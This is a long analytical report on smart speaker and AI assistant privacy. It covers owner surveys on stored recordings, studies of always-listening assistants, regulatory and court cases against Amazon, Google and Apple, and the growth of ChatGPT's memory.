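In February 2019, two months before the first report on Alexa's human reviewers, many owners did not know what happened to their recordings, which made the lack of useful privacy policies matter more. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Each owner answered questions about five of their own stored recordings, which a browser extension picked at random and the researchers never heard. Participants were therefore judging real recordings instead of "data" in general, and one was "kind of shocked" to hear a son's voice.

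### How many owners knew they could delete recordings

About 48% of the owners knew that the company kept their recordings indefinitely, while 41% thought it kept them temporarily and 4% thought it kept nothing. Of the 116 owners, 51 knew about the web page for reviewing past requests, 28 of those knew they could delete recordings there, and nine had done so. Since most owners didn't know about this option, their not deleting recordings is poor evidence that they didn't mind the company keeping them. But the 19 who knew about it and had never used it said they had nothing that needed deleting.

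Other surveys also found gaps in knowledge, though of different sizes. After the 2019 disclosures, YouGov found that 37% of owners were wrong or unsure about what happened to their voice commands. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites a study in which 27% of users did not know they could delete their history, compared with about three quarters in the browser study. The questions and samples differed, so neither figure is a safe estimate for all owners.

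The browser study also used a random sample of stored recordings, unlike the leaked Google clips. Owners judged more than 10% of their clips to be unintended, even though the extension had already removed those that the assistant recognised as mistakes. This is about ten times the rate in the *Garner* order, which was one false wake per 100 recordings. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, because if a television character says "Alexa" and nobody in the room wanted the speaker to wake, the recording is unintended but the wake is not false. Owners also sometimes had to guess what another person had meant. Still, the result makes the court's low figure look less reliable.

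### What they wanted and what they did

Owners mostly objected to how long the company kept their recordings. They considered storage for a week acceptable for 91% of the clips and storage for a year acceptable for only 58%, and they considered permanent storage unacceptable for 47%. Nearly two thirds wanted a fixed limit, and the median limit they chose was 28 days. When Amazon and Google introduced automatic deletion later that year, the shortest period they offered was three months.

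Owners also cared about who used the recordings and why. They found quality control by a person unacceptable for 31% of clips, compared with 15% when a computer did it. They found it unacceptable to use 49% of clips for the company's own promotional offers, and 65% for other companies' offers. Many of these owners would presumably have disliked the ad targeting that Iqbal and colleagues later inferred.

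Yet when asked in the survey whether they would delete the clip they had just heard, owners said yes for only 26% of clips, and more than half of the owners would have deleted none. These answers are compatible, because someone can think that Amazon shouldn't keep a request for jazz forever without wanting to spend time deleting it. An automatic time limit suits such a person better than a delete button, and 78% said they would probably turn one on. That is only a stated intention, but figures on how many people use the settings introduced later could test it.

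In July 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub had 17 users in and around a US university town keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). None had considered privacy when choosing where to put the speaker, and none recorded any attempt to protect their privacy in the diary. Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, one of them to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Fifteen knew about the stored recordings, but only one had deleted any.

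The interviews also help explain why people ignored these controls. Four users said that muting the speaker defeated the purpose of a hands-free device. Others doubted that the button worked, and nine said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker. We can't tell from low usage whether people distrust the mute button or don't care about privacy, because both groups leave it alone. Several users wanted something like a browser's private mode, which would stop the company from saving a request.

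How many owners seem worried depends on the question. In the browser study, 72% said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, while Carnegie Mellon cites a Pew survey in which more than half of owners were somewhat or very concerned about the data their speakers collected. *What's up with Privacy?* (2017) found that even technically skilled users were not fully aware that the devices always listen, and that they became more concerned when the researchers told them.

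Surveys of owners also leave out people whose privacy concerns kept them from buying a speaker. Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had considered a speaker and decided against it, excluding anyone put off mainly by the price. Nine saw too little use for one and eight had privacy concerns. In US surveys of people without a speaker, privacy was a distant fourth among the reasons for not owning one in 2018. By 2020 one in three gave it as a reason, according to Voicebot's *Privacy concerns rise significantly as 1 in 3 consumers cite it* (2020).

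### Resigned, or satisfied with the trade

*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) offers one explanation for why people keep devices that worry them. It defines digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider this a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. For example, an owner who has seen one privacy setting disappear might reasonably decide not to spend an evening on the others.

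In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper used a 2015 survey of Americans to challenge marketers' claim that people willingly exchange data for benefits. Most respondents did not think discounts were a fair exchange for their data. More than half did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*. Ignorance did not explain why people gave up their data. But the survey was about marketing in general, and it is easier to avoid smart speakers than online shops.

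People who keep their smart speakers may have decided that the device is worth the loss of privacy, since owning one is optional and anyone can unplug it. Eleven of the 17 users in Lau and colleagues' study said that they had made this trade or were willing to, and one called it "a trade off that's worth making". Most recordings are also mundane, so it may be sensible not to spend time managing them.

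The interviews suggest that both explanations can be true of the same person. The two users who had considered the trade most carefully were also the most resigned. Both had once guarded their data closely, but gave up when avoiding the big companies' services became too inconvenient. They judged the speaker worth having, but they already thought their privacy was lost. The other six users had either not noticed a trade or avoided thinking about it, so neither explanation describes them well.

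Both explanations predict that owners will keep the speaker and leave its settings alone, so the low uptake of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" fits either one. It also fits ignorance. Offering owners an effective privacy setting with no drawbacks would not show which explanation is right, because satisfied owners might use it too.

A better experiment would tell a group of owners about a setting that protects their recordings but disables a feature they use. A random half would also get convincing proof that the setting works. If many more people in that half turned it on, the others probably held back because they felt it was futile. If uptake stayed low even among people who believed the proof, they probably valued the feature more than the protection. Researchers could also follow the same owners through a change for the worse, such as losing a privacy option. People who had weighed the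 trade-off should reconsider it, while resigned people might do nothing.

None of these studies did this. *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores* (Liu and Malkin, 2022) comes closest, with an experiment in which 214 people chose apps from a mock store for an imaginary assistant that listens all the time. Each participant chose apps for one version of the assistant, then for a second version with different privacy protections. In the control version, every app could hear everything. The "topic" version let an app hear only speech on its subject, and the "network" version limited what an app could send out of the home.

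| Average number of apps installed | Control | Topic | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version a participant saw | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Second version a participant saw | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

In the first round, the protections made no clear difference to how many apps people installed. In the second, people installed significantly fewer apps on the unprotected assistant. Everyone who saw it second had just used a protected one, so they knew what was missing. This suggests that accepting the first version offered is weak evidence that someone has weighed the privacy trade-off. The response to better protection is also evidence that people aren't completely resigned to losing privacy.

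The experiment did not measure whether participants felt powerless, and their choices did not affect their own privacy. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Only 29% opened the permissions section of any app, although the survey had already described each version's protections to everyone.

Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025) look beyond individual owners in *Data disaffection*, a term they use for the "structural cultivation of accepting data accumulation as inevitable". If they are right, this cultivation may be partly why an owner is satisfied with the trade, which would make the two explanations even harder to separate.

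### Asking about assistants that did not exist

*Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 178 Americans in January 2019 about assistants that would listen without a wake word and offer help unprompted. Participants each heard a two-minute recording of a real conversation between friends, relatives or partners. They imagined being one of the speakers and suggested three services the assistant could offer, such as booking a doctor's appointment after someone mentioned an illness. They then said whether they would let it use the conversation for each service.

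Participants refused access to the conversation for 47% of the services, allowed access to part of it for 25% and to all of it for 28%. About 30% of participants refused every service, and 39% allowed every service some use of the audio. Eight people would allow a service only if the assistant asked first, especially before it bought something or contacted someone.

Smart speaker owners were more willing to share than non-owners. After accounting for how useful, comfortable and sensitive each participant found the proposal, owners' odds of granting more access were about 2.1 times those of non-owners (regression coefficient 0.76). The researchers suggest that owners grew more comfortable through experience, which would fit the trust hypothesis. But people who were already comfortable with microphones may have been more likely to buy a speaker. To distinguish between these explanations, a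 study would have to question the same people before and after they bought one.

People can also misjudge how they would react to a product they have never used. These participants rated services they had thought of themselves, which probably made the services seem more useful, and the private remarks were someone else's. Now that Amazon sells the Bee wearable, researchers could ask similar questions of people who use such a device every day, and of their friends.

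In *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) invited 23 pairs of people who knew each other to talk on video calls about cooking dinner, weekend plans and a holiday. A researcher listened and played the part of an always-listening assistant, putting suggestions and permission requests on a shared screen. If someone asked whether it was warm in Hawaii, a request might appear for the weather app to share the word "Hawaii".

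The pairs tried three designs. The first showed an approval prompt every time an app was about to share something. The second, "Rules", also let people always allow or always deny a type of information for one app, which is a standing permission. The third, "Learning", showed prompts once or twice per app and then supposedly predicted the user's answers.

Participants approved most requests. When they refused one, they usually did so because they didn't need the service, such as directions to a place they knew. The researchers also planted three apps that asked for irrelevant speech, including a bedtime story app that requested the last thing someone had said. Participants refused more than three quarters of these requests. The prompts therefore offered some protection, although people mostly thought the odd requests were software errors and blamed the assistant instead of the app.

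Everyone found constant prompts annoying. A slight majority preferred Learning to Rules. Rules confused nearly half of the users, for example about whether "always allow" covered one app or any app that wanted the same information. A less obvious problem with Learning is that people refused some requests because they seemed intrusive and others because the service wasn't useful just then, and software that can't tell these reasons apart will learn the wrong preferences.

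Many participants liked a fourth idea even more: approving everything automatically and letting users check later. But only a minority had opened the review page during the sessions. If that is any guide, most people would be interrupted less but would seldom check what they had allowed.

Participants worried most that the assistant might act on its own, for example by buying tickets, messaging friends or cancelling a dinner before the people talking had reached a decision. They worried much less about it looking things up. The study is better evidence than a questionnaire because people responded to actual prompts. But each session lasted only five or ten minutes, the apps were not real, and suggestions arrived 5 to 25 seconds late. Finding out whether people still read the prompts after several months would require data from everyday use.

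### Guests, children and people who work in the home

In the browser study, owners said about a third of their clips were mainly of someone else in the household and 4% were of a guest. They were often more protective of these recordings than of their own. Of the 52 people who wanted to delete at least one clip, seven gave a child's voice as a reason and four gave a guest's. But of the 20 or so owners who had come across other people's recordings while reviewing their history, only four had discussed one with the person recorded.

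People who share a home may not know who can listen to their recordings. About 72% of the owners believed that nobody else in the household had access to the recordings, but many of them also said that someone else had the speaker's app or a link to the account. Malkin and colleagues estimate that up to 28% of all participants may have been mistaken. Google could separate people's histories by voice, but it stored requests from unrecognised voices, including guests', in the account of the first person to set up this feature. A guest who wanted her request deleted would have had to ask that person to do it.

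Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 users, two of whom lived with a speaker their spouse had set up. Neither of the two knew it had a mute button. Another user listened to what house sitters had asked his speaker while he was away. He found this entertaining and called it "a little voyeuristic", but the interviews don't include the house sitters' view. One parent wanted to keep the children's requests forever, like baby pictures.

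Some researchers now ask hosts about their guests. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), an interview study of smart speaker users in Saudi homes, included a question about whether they tell guests about the speaker. A friend who learns about the speaker can ask the host to unplug it, but a nanny or cleaner may not want to object to an employer's speaker, and she can't avoid the room if she works there. Studies that recruit only owners can't measure how often these workers stay silent.

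Malkin and colleagues suggest using owners' concern for others to improve privacy settings, by asking owners to choose a setting for somebody else instead of themselves. For example, an owner who has never thought about recordings of her own music requests might have to decide how long Amazon should keep recordings of the babysitter.

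## What regulators and courts established

Guests, children and cleaners can't change the settings on an owner's smart speaker, and most owners don't change them either, so legal limits matter a great deal. Since 2019, regulators and courts in Europe and the United States have examined all three big voice assistants. The main cases have led to payments and new rules but hardly any findings that a company broke the law, because the companies usually settled or changed their practices first.

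### Europe's three-month power

On 1 August 2019, three weeks after VRT NWS reported on the leaked Google recordings, Hamburg's privacy regulator opened a case aimed at banning human review of Google Assistant recordings. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company's lead regulator is normally the one in the country of its European headquarters, which for Google is Ireland. Hamburg used an urgency procedure that allows another regulator to act, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months.

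Hamburg didn't have to issue the ban because Google had already stopped the review and promised not to resume it anywhere in the EU for at least three months. That was more than Hamburg could have ordered. Hamburg never decided whether the review had been lawful, and Google itself set the long-term rules that followed.

In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB said that a company can process a user's request without separate consent but needs consent to access data on the device for other purposes, such as improving its software. It also said that keeping personal data until the user asks for its deletion does not meet the GDPR's limits on storage. The FTC later said that Alexa did this by default. The guidelines explain how Europe's regulators interpret the law, but they don't impose fines, and a court may disagree with them.

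Action on Siri took much longer. *French Siri Spying Lawsuit* quotes a report that Thomas Le Bonniec listened to thousands of recordings in 2019 while working for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland. He took his concerns to the French and Irish privacy regulators, but the Irish regulator closed the case in 2022 without investigating, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Apple faces French investigation over Siri user privacy breach*. In February 2025 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint based on his testimony.

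That October, the Paris prosecutor's office said it had referred the investigation to France's cybercrime office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025). Apple pointed to a January blog post in which it said it keeps Siri audio only with the user's consent. This may well be true, but Apple adopted that rule after the 2019 disclosures, and Le Bonniec's testimony is about what he heard that year.

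### The US government's case against Amazon

The most detailed official account of Amazon's handling of Alexa data is the complaint that the US government filed for the FTC on 31 May 2023. The complaint relies on two laws. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and its rule let companies keep personal information from children under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary, and let parents have it deleted. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers of any age.

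More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon said it kept their recordings indefinitely to respond to their commands, let parents review the recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The first two reasons are weak, since a command takes seconds to answer and few parents need to check what a child asked four years ago. The third is stronger, because children speak differently from adults and Amazon did need recordings of them. The FTC replied that even this did not require keeping the recordings forever, but no court ruled on that question.

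The complaint also alleges that until mid-2019, when users deleted a recording, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcript and continued to use it to improve its products. The app removed the "play" button and the text together, so even a careful user would have thought that both the audio and the transcript were gone.

Amazon had a similar problem with location data from the Alexa app. In February 2018, it discovered that it was keeping data users had asked it to delete. It recorded the problem as corrected that October, learned in April 2019 that it wasn't, and took action that September. It then found further errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. These failures look more like bad engineering than a deliberate plan. But Amazon employees regularly used data from these storage locations to improve Alexa, and the company never told the affected users.

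Amazon also gave more employees access to recordings than its own rules allowed. Many of the 30,000 who could open them did not work on Alexa products. The FTC argued that users could not reasonably avoid such harms because they had no way to check whether Amazon had deleted their data. The argument that users consented to each new permission has the same weakness, because they cannot check whether a company keeps to what they agreed to.

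The dates in the complaint also suggest that Amazon may have changed its privacy settings under regulatory pressure. Amazon introduced automatic deletion in September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from the company. In the same month, the excessive access to recordings ended and Amazon took its corrective action on location data. The FTC's demand may not have been the cause, because the press was also reporting on human review that summer. But a change that looks voluntary may follow pressure that the public can't see, which makes it harder to find a company that narrowed a permission without being pressured.

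### What the order cost Amazon and what it changed

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). The court entered the order in July 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The claims about the 30,000 employees and the failed deletions therefore remain allegations, although Amazon agreed to pay and to accept binding rules to settle them.

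The complaint puts Amazon's sales at well over 100 million Echo devices, so the penalty comes to less than

$25,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = $0.25 per device.

The government sought civil penalties only for violations of the children's rule, so the $25 million penalty is better measured against the 800,000 child profiles, at about $31 each. It was small relative to Amazon's annual revenue, which the complaint gives as over $380 billion. At that rate, Amazon takes in $25 million in about 35 minutes.

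The order requires Amazon to delete recordings, transcripts and location data when users ask. Amazon may not then use them to create or improve any "data product", a term that covers models and inferences as well as services. But it may keep using any data product it made before the deletion. If Amazon used a recording to train a speech model in January and the user deletes the recording in June, Amazon can still use the model.

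A practical argument for this exception is that it is hard to remove one person's contribution from a trained model. But the exception also means that deletion stops only future uses. Samuel Levine, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the agency's press release that COPPA does not allow companies to keep children's data forever, "certainly not to train their algorithms". The order doesn't require Amazon to undo training that had already happened.

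The order still lets Amazon keep data indefinitely by default for adults and for children who keep using Alexa. Amazon must delete the information in a child's profile after 18 months without use, unless a parent asks to keep it. The order also requires a privacy programme for 20 years, but only for location data.

The rule on unused child profiles should be added to the ledger of Alexa's changes, as the fifth narrowing against twelve widenings. It would be the first narrowing that takes effect when the user does nothing, and the only entry between September 2021 and March 2025. Because a regulator had to impose it, the rule refutes only the strictest form of the ratchet hypothesis.

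### Settlements with Apple and Google

Private lawsuits have cost the companies more than regulators have. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded private conversations. In the agreement, quoted in Axios' *Apple reaches $95 million settlement in Siri lawsuit. What to know* (2025), Apple "continues to deny any and all alleged wrongdoing and liability". The court gave final approval in October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the law firms that brought the case.

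People could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. According to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*, Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish an explanation of how users can opt in to sharing their audio. The deletion may be worth more than the $20 to someone recorded in that period, although it came at least six years after the recording.

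The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that Apple could owe as much as $1.5 billion after a trial, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*. The $95 million settlement was about 6% of that. A low percentage may mean that the case was weak, the estimate was high, or both sides wanted to avoid a trial, so the size of a settlement is weak evidence of whether the claims were true.

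A judge in San Jose gave final approval on 13 October 2026 to a $68 million settlement of the case against Google, which began in July 2019. Google denies wrongdoing. About 1.49 million people filed claims, and the lawyers receive roughly $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. That leaves an average of less than $30 per claim.

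People who bought a Google device can expect $18 to $56, while those whose conversations were recorded by mistake can expect only $2 to $10. These amounts seem the wrong way round if the main harm was the recording, but they reflect a 2022 ruling. The judge let buyers sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to certify a class of people recorded by mistake or a class of people whose recordings had gone to human reviewers. Buyers can show receipts, but it is much harder to show, for millions of people at once, who was speaking near a device when it activated by mistake.

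### Why Illinois could be more expensive

The largest potential liability comes from Alexa's Voice ID feature. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their voiceprints, why, and how long it will keep them, and to get their written release first. In November 2025 a federal judge certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Amazon accepts that about 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses enrolled in Voice ID between 2017 and 2023, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a law firm's podcast.

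The statute sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. With one violation per person, the total would be

1,180,000 × $1,000 = $1.18 billion, or 1,180,000 × $5,000 = $5.9 billion.

Even the lower figure is 47 times the federal penalty, but it is an upper limit for a case in which Amazon denies the allegations and no court has found it liable.

The dispute is partly about the wording of Amazon's enrolment screens, which asked for permission to "create, use, improve, and store your Voice ID". The plaintiffs object that the screens never used the terms "voiceprint" or "biometric identifier", and Amazon is likely to argue that a Voice ID isn't a voiceprint. Users who read several phrases aloud so that Alexa could learn their voices presumably had some idea of what they were doing, but the product name "Voice ID" didn't tell them how long Amazon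 would keep the data.

The Alexa Voice ID case can proceed as a class action because all the class members saw the same screens, so a court can judge those screens once for everyone. The judge rejected one proposed class representative because he had enrolled in Voice ID years after the lawsuit began and should have known what it did. In March 2026, an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the class. A first mediation had failed to produce a settlement, and the parties scheduled a second for 29 October, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025).

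### How disclosure defeated the deception claims

*Garner v. Amazon*, which supplied the figures on false wakes, also shows that a company risks little when it describes a practice in documents that few people read. Kaeli Garner sued in June 2021. In 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik ruled that people who had registered an Alexa device had consented to the recording, and he dismissed their wiretap claims (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed*, 2022). In July 2025 he let registered users across the country sue together under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. On 31 March 2026 he dismissed the named plaintiffs' claim under that law too.

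To win, the users had to prove, among other things, that Amazon had acted unfairly or deceptively and that this had caused them an injury. Washington law measures deception by the "net impression" that a company's statements leave on a reasonable consumer. Users don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

Most of their claims failed at this step. Amazon had disclosed during registration that false wakes occur, and had stated in its FAQ since 2014 that recordings would include some audio from before the wake word. It had also disclosed that it kept recordings and used them to improve its services. Amazon had never told consumers how often false wakes happen, but the judge did not find that this omission made any of its statements misleading.

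The plaintiffs objected that nobody has to accept an FAQ. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington answered that this would matter for consent, but deception depended on whether the disclosures as a whole would mislead people, and Amazon's FAQ was easy to find and clearly written. The judge accepted that a company could bury a necessary fact so deep that much of the public would miss it, but he did not think Amazon had.

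He was willing to assume that Amazon had misled people by failing to make clear, before 2019, that it kept and used false wakes, and by breaking its promise to delete recordings on request. But none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete anything, and undisputed evidence showed that no reviewer had heard their false wakes. Their remaining complaint, that Amazon had used valuable voice data without paying for it, failed on causation because they offered no evidence that they had read the documents they called misleading.

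Together, the two parts of the ruling leave most users without a claim. An accurate disclosure protects the company even if the user never saw it, and a misleading one protects it in practice unless the user did see it. Many owners read none of the terms, so they lose under both parts. The two parts are consistent because the first concerns what the documents would tell a reader, while the second concerns what harmed a particular person.

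The causation rule is partly fair, because a sentence that nobody read can't have directly persuaded anyone to buy a speaker. But disclosures can also reach people indirectly. If Amazon had plainly described its use of accidental recordings in 2017, a journalist might have written about it, and some buyers who never read the terms might have read the article. The plaintiffs would have needed evidence of this, which would be hard to find.

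In April 2026 the users asked the judge to reinstate their class claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about what Amazon disclosed. On 15 May Amazon urged him to refuse, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

### When a broad sentence covers a specific use

The judge took his rule on disclosure from *Gray v. Amazon*, a case about advertising. James Gray and Scott Horton sued in June 2022, after Iqbal and colleagues released their audit of Alexa and targeted ads. According to Law Street Media, Amazon replied that it uses records of what people do through Alexa to choose ads, but not their voice recordings. On this account, an order for dog food may lead to ads for dog toys, but Amazon does not use the recording of that order to choose them.

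The trial court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2024. The appeals court held that Amazon had made clear in its privacy notice that it would use voice data for targeted advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Lawsuit Over Advertising Use of Alexa Recordings* (2024). Gray and Horton asked for another hearing. They argued that Amazon had not stated in any document that it might use Alexa recordings to target ads, and that the ruling would reward companies for being "intentionally vague". The court refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*.

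Companies have an incentive to keep their privacy notices vague. The notice quoted in *Garner* allows Amazon to use information for "customizing future shopping for you", a phrase that can cover practices the company hasn't yet invented. If a user accepts it on the first day, later uses may never count as a wider permission in law, even if they would surprise her. A company that lists its uses precisely has to update the list, and critics can object to each update. Still, Amazon clarified its privacy pages after the audit, though no court had ordered it to.

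### Which bystanders can still sue

The plaintiffs who kept their claims in *Garner*, Lorlie Tesoriero of Washington, Ricky Babani of Florida and Caron Watkins of Maryland, had never registered a device. They can continue to sue under state and federal wiretap laws, but only over false wakes, when Alexa records without anyone meaning to activate it. When someone speaks to Alexa on purpose, Amazon is a party to the conversation under federal law. Tesoriero's commands also implied consent under Washington law, because Alexa can't work without recording them. The judge treated false wakes differently because the speakers meant their words to stay within the household and were not using any technology.

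Amazon argued that Tesoriero had accepted this risk by living with the device. She knew about the wake word and had created a voice profile so that Alexa would understand her accent. The judge said that none of this proved she knew Alexa could record conversations not meant for it. Amazon's policies were "somewhere on the internet", and she had no duty to look for them.

Tesoriero's claim stops in 2021, however. The judge held that she had consented to any later recordings because she kept living with the speaker after suing over false wakes, when she clearly knew about them. The rule makes sense for someone who can easily avoid the device. But Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up the speaker, so to avoid it she would have had to persuade him to remove it or leave her own home. A nanny who reads about false wakes and then goes back to work might face the same argument.

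Plaintiffs must also prove the surviving claims one recording at a time. Washington's law protects private conversations, and a false wake may contain only a cough or a few meaningless words. Under federal law, a jury will have to decide whether Amazon recorded people intentionally, given that it sold the devices knowing some false wakes would occur.

In 2025 the judge in a US privacy suit against Amazon let registered Alexa users sue as a class but refused to let bystanders do so, partly because the bystanders had no method for counting the unauthorised recordings of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). Unlike registered users, bystanders had not agreed to the terms, but each must sue alone and bear the full cost, which few people will do over a handful of short recordings.

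### How long remedies took

Delays occurred at different stages for different practices. If a practice's start date is unclear, the table uses "by" with a date when the practice already existed.

| Practice | Existed from | Became public | Company's first change | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review Google Assistant recordings | By 2019 | July 2019 | July 2019 | Hamburg obtains a pause, August 2019; settlement approved, October 2026 |
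| People review Siri recordings | By 2019 | July 2019 | August 2019 | Settlement approved, October 2025; French investigation |
| People review Alexa recordings | By 2019 | April 2019 | August 2019 | Deception claim dismissed, March 2026 |
| Alexa keeps recordings indefinitely by default | 2014 | Amazon disclosed it | September 2019, as an option | Order covers unused child profiles, July 2023 |
| Amazon keeps deleted location data | January 2018 | May 2023 | September 2019, with errors until 2022 | Order, July 2023 |
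| 30,000 employees can open Alexa recordings | August 2018 | May 2023 | September 2019 | Order, July 2023 |
| Amazon creates voiceprints, as users allege | October 2017 | By July 2019, in a lawsuit | None known | Class certified, November 2025 |
| Amazon uses Alexa commands to target ads | By 2022 | 2022 | Clearer privacy pages | Amazon wins on appeal, May 2024 |

The companies changed their practices within days or a few months of the leaks about human review, but the courts took years. Google's users waited more than seven years after the leak for a court to approve their settlement. The lawsuits did not cause the 2019 changes, though the fear of lawsuits may have contributed.

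With employee access, nearly all of the delay came before the public knew about the alleged problem. The FTC made it public more than three and a half years after it had ended, so nobody outside Amazon could have protected themselves in time.

The exposure hypothesis therefore needs a qualification. Publicity can make a company retreat quickly, but an investigation may do the same in private, years before anyone can read about it. The table also omits practices that never became public, so it probably makes exposure look faster than it usually is.

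### From voice assistants to agents

Some of these rules already apply to agents. The 2023 order defines Alexa to include "any comparable successor or replacement service", which very probably covers Alexa+. If a user deletes a conversation with Alexa+, Amazon has to delete the recording and the transcript.

The order is less helpful with persistent memory. Suppose Alexa+ infers from a conversation in March that a user is vegetarian, and the user deletes the conversation in May. The inference looks like a data product created before the deletion. If so, the order would let Amazon keep using it. Parents have a stronger position because Amazon must, at their request, delete all the personal information Alexa collected from their child. The order's drafters were thinking mainly of recordings, but an assistant's memory may retain the important information from a recording long after the audio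 is deleted.

Another dispute concerns whether an agent that enters a user's account needs permission from anyone besides the user. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI tool could enter customers' Amazon accounts, compare products and place orders for them. Amazon alleged that the tool's requests resembled ordinary browsing, that it broke Amazon's terms, and that it sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), she found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and Californian computer crime laws because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.

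On this reasoning, a customer can't authorise an agent to use her account if the shop objects. Amazon has a legitimate security concern, since a shop has to deal with the consequences when an agent mishandles an account. It also has a commercial reason to keep out a rival's shopping agent while it offers its own. The courts suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal, so it never took effect. The appeals court issued its own decision on 4 August, so the March ruling did not settle the matter. WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the August decision as addressing the legal status of such tools.

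Regulators have so far mostly given warnings about AI agents. In January 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office published a "tech futures" report on agentic AI. The office stressed that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they develop or use handle personal information. It named several risks, including purposes so broad that they permit almost any task, and agents that process more information than a task needs. The email assistant that can read and send everything in a mailbox is an example of both. The report was early thinking rather than formal guidance, so it leaves open how narrow the purpose of a general assistant can be.

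In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they run companion chatbots. It also asked how they use or share the personal information that people reveal in conversation. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The study was more about conversation than about AI acting through people's accounts.

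An earlier FTC warning is more relevant to permission creep. In February 2024, FTC staff told AI companies that quietly loosening their privacy terms and applying the new terms to data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. The warning might cover an assistant that starts using years of old conversations for a new purpose. It would be harder to apply to a company whose original privacy notice was broad enough to allow that purpose.

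## How memory, data use and account access have changed in AI assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that its chatbot, ChatGPT, could now draw on everything a user had discussed with it before. This gave years of old conversations a new use, which is roughly what the FTC's staff had warned AI companies about in 2024, although OpenAI announced the change openly. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that this pointed towards AI systems that "get to know you over your life".

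### From a list of facts to every past chat

ChatGPT's first persistent memory was a list of saved details. OpenAI began testing it with a small share of users on 13 February 2024, according to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). If a user mentioned a toddler who loved jellyfish, ChatGPT could save that and later suggest a jellyfish for the child's birthday card. Users could tell ChatGPT what to save, but it also saved facts without being asked. Users could read the list and delete anything on it. That September, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notice that appears whenever the list changes.

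The April 2025 version also uses information ChatGPT has gathered from past chats, but users cannot see a complete list of it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can correct, but warns that it may leave things out. ChatGPT can also show which chats or files contributed to an answer, though this may also be incomplete. Users could check everything on the list in 2024, but ChatGPT now stores more about them and lets them check less of it.

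Memory is on by default, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *How to protect your privacy from ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. When OpenAI extended memory to past chats, it left the extension off for people who had already opted out of memory. That was more considerate than Amazon's decision to end "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" for people who had chosen it. But people who had left memory on in 2024 had accepted a system that kept a list of facts about them, and the extension allowed it to use any of their old conversations.

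The change to ChatGPT's memory was probably a change in kind. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that it made "a huge difference to the way ChatGPT works". It is still a weak example of function creep on Koops's definition, because OpenAI publicised it and people could argue about it. Paying users got it first, except in places such as the UK and the European Economic Area. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that draws only on recent conversations.

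In 2025, OpenAI named only saved facts and past chats as sources for ChatGPT's memory. That memory can now also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Someone who linked their Gmail account to find an old receipt may not expect their email to affect ChatGPT's answers on other topics.

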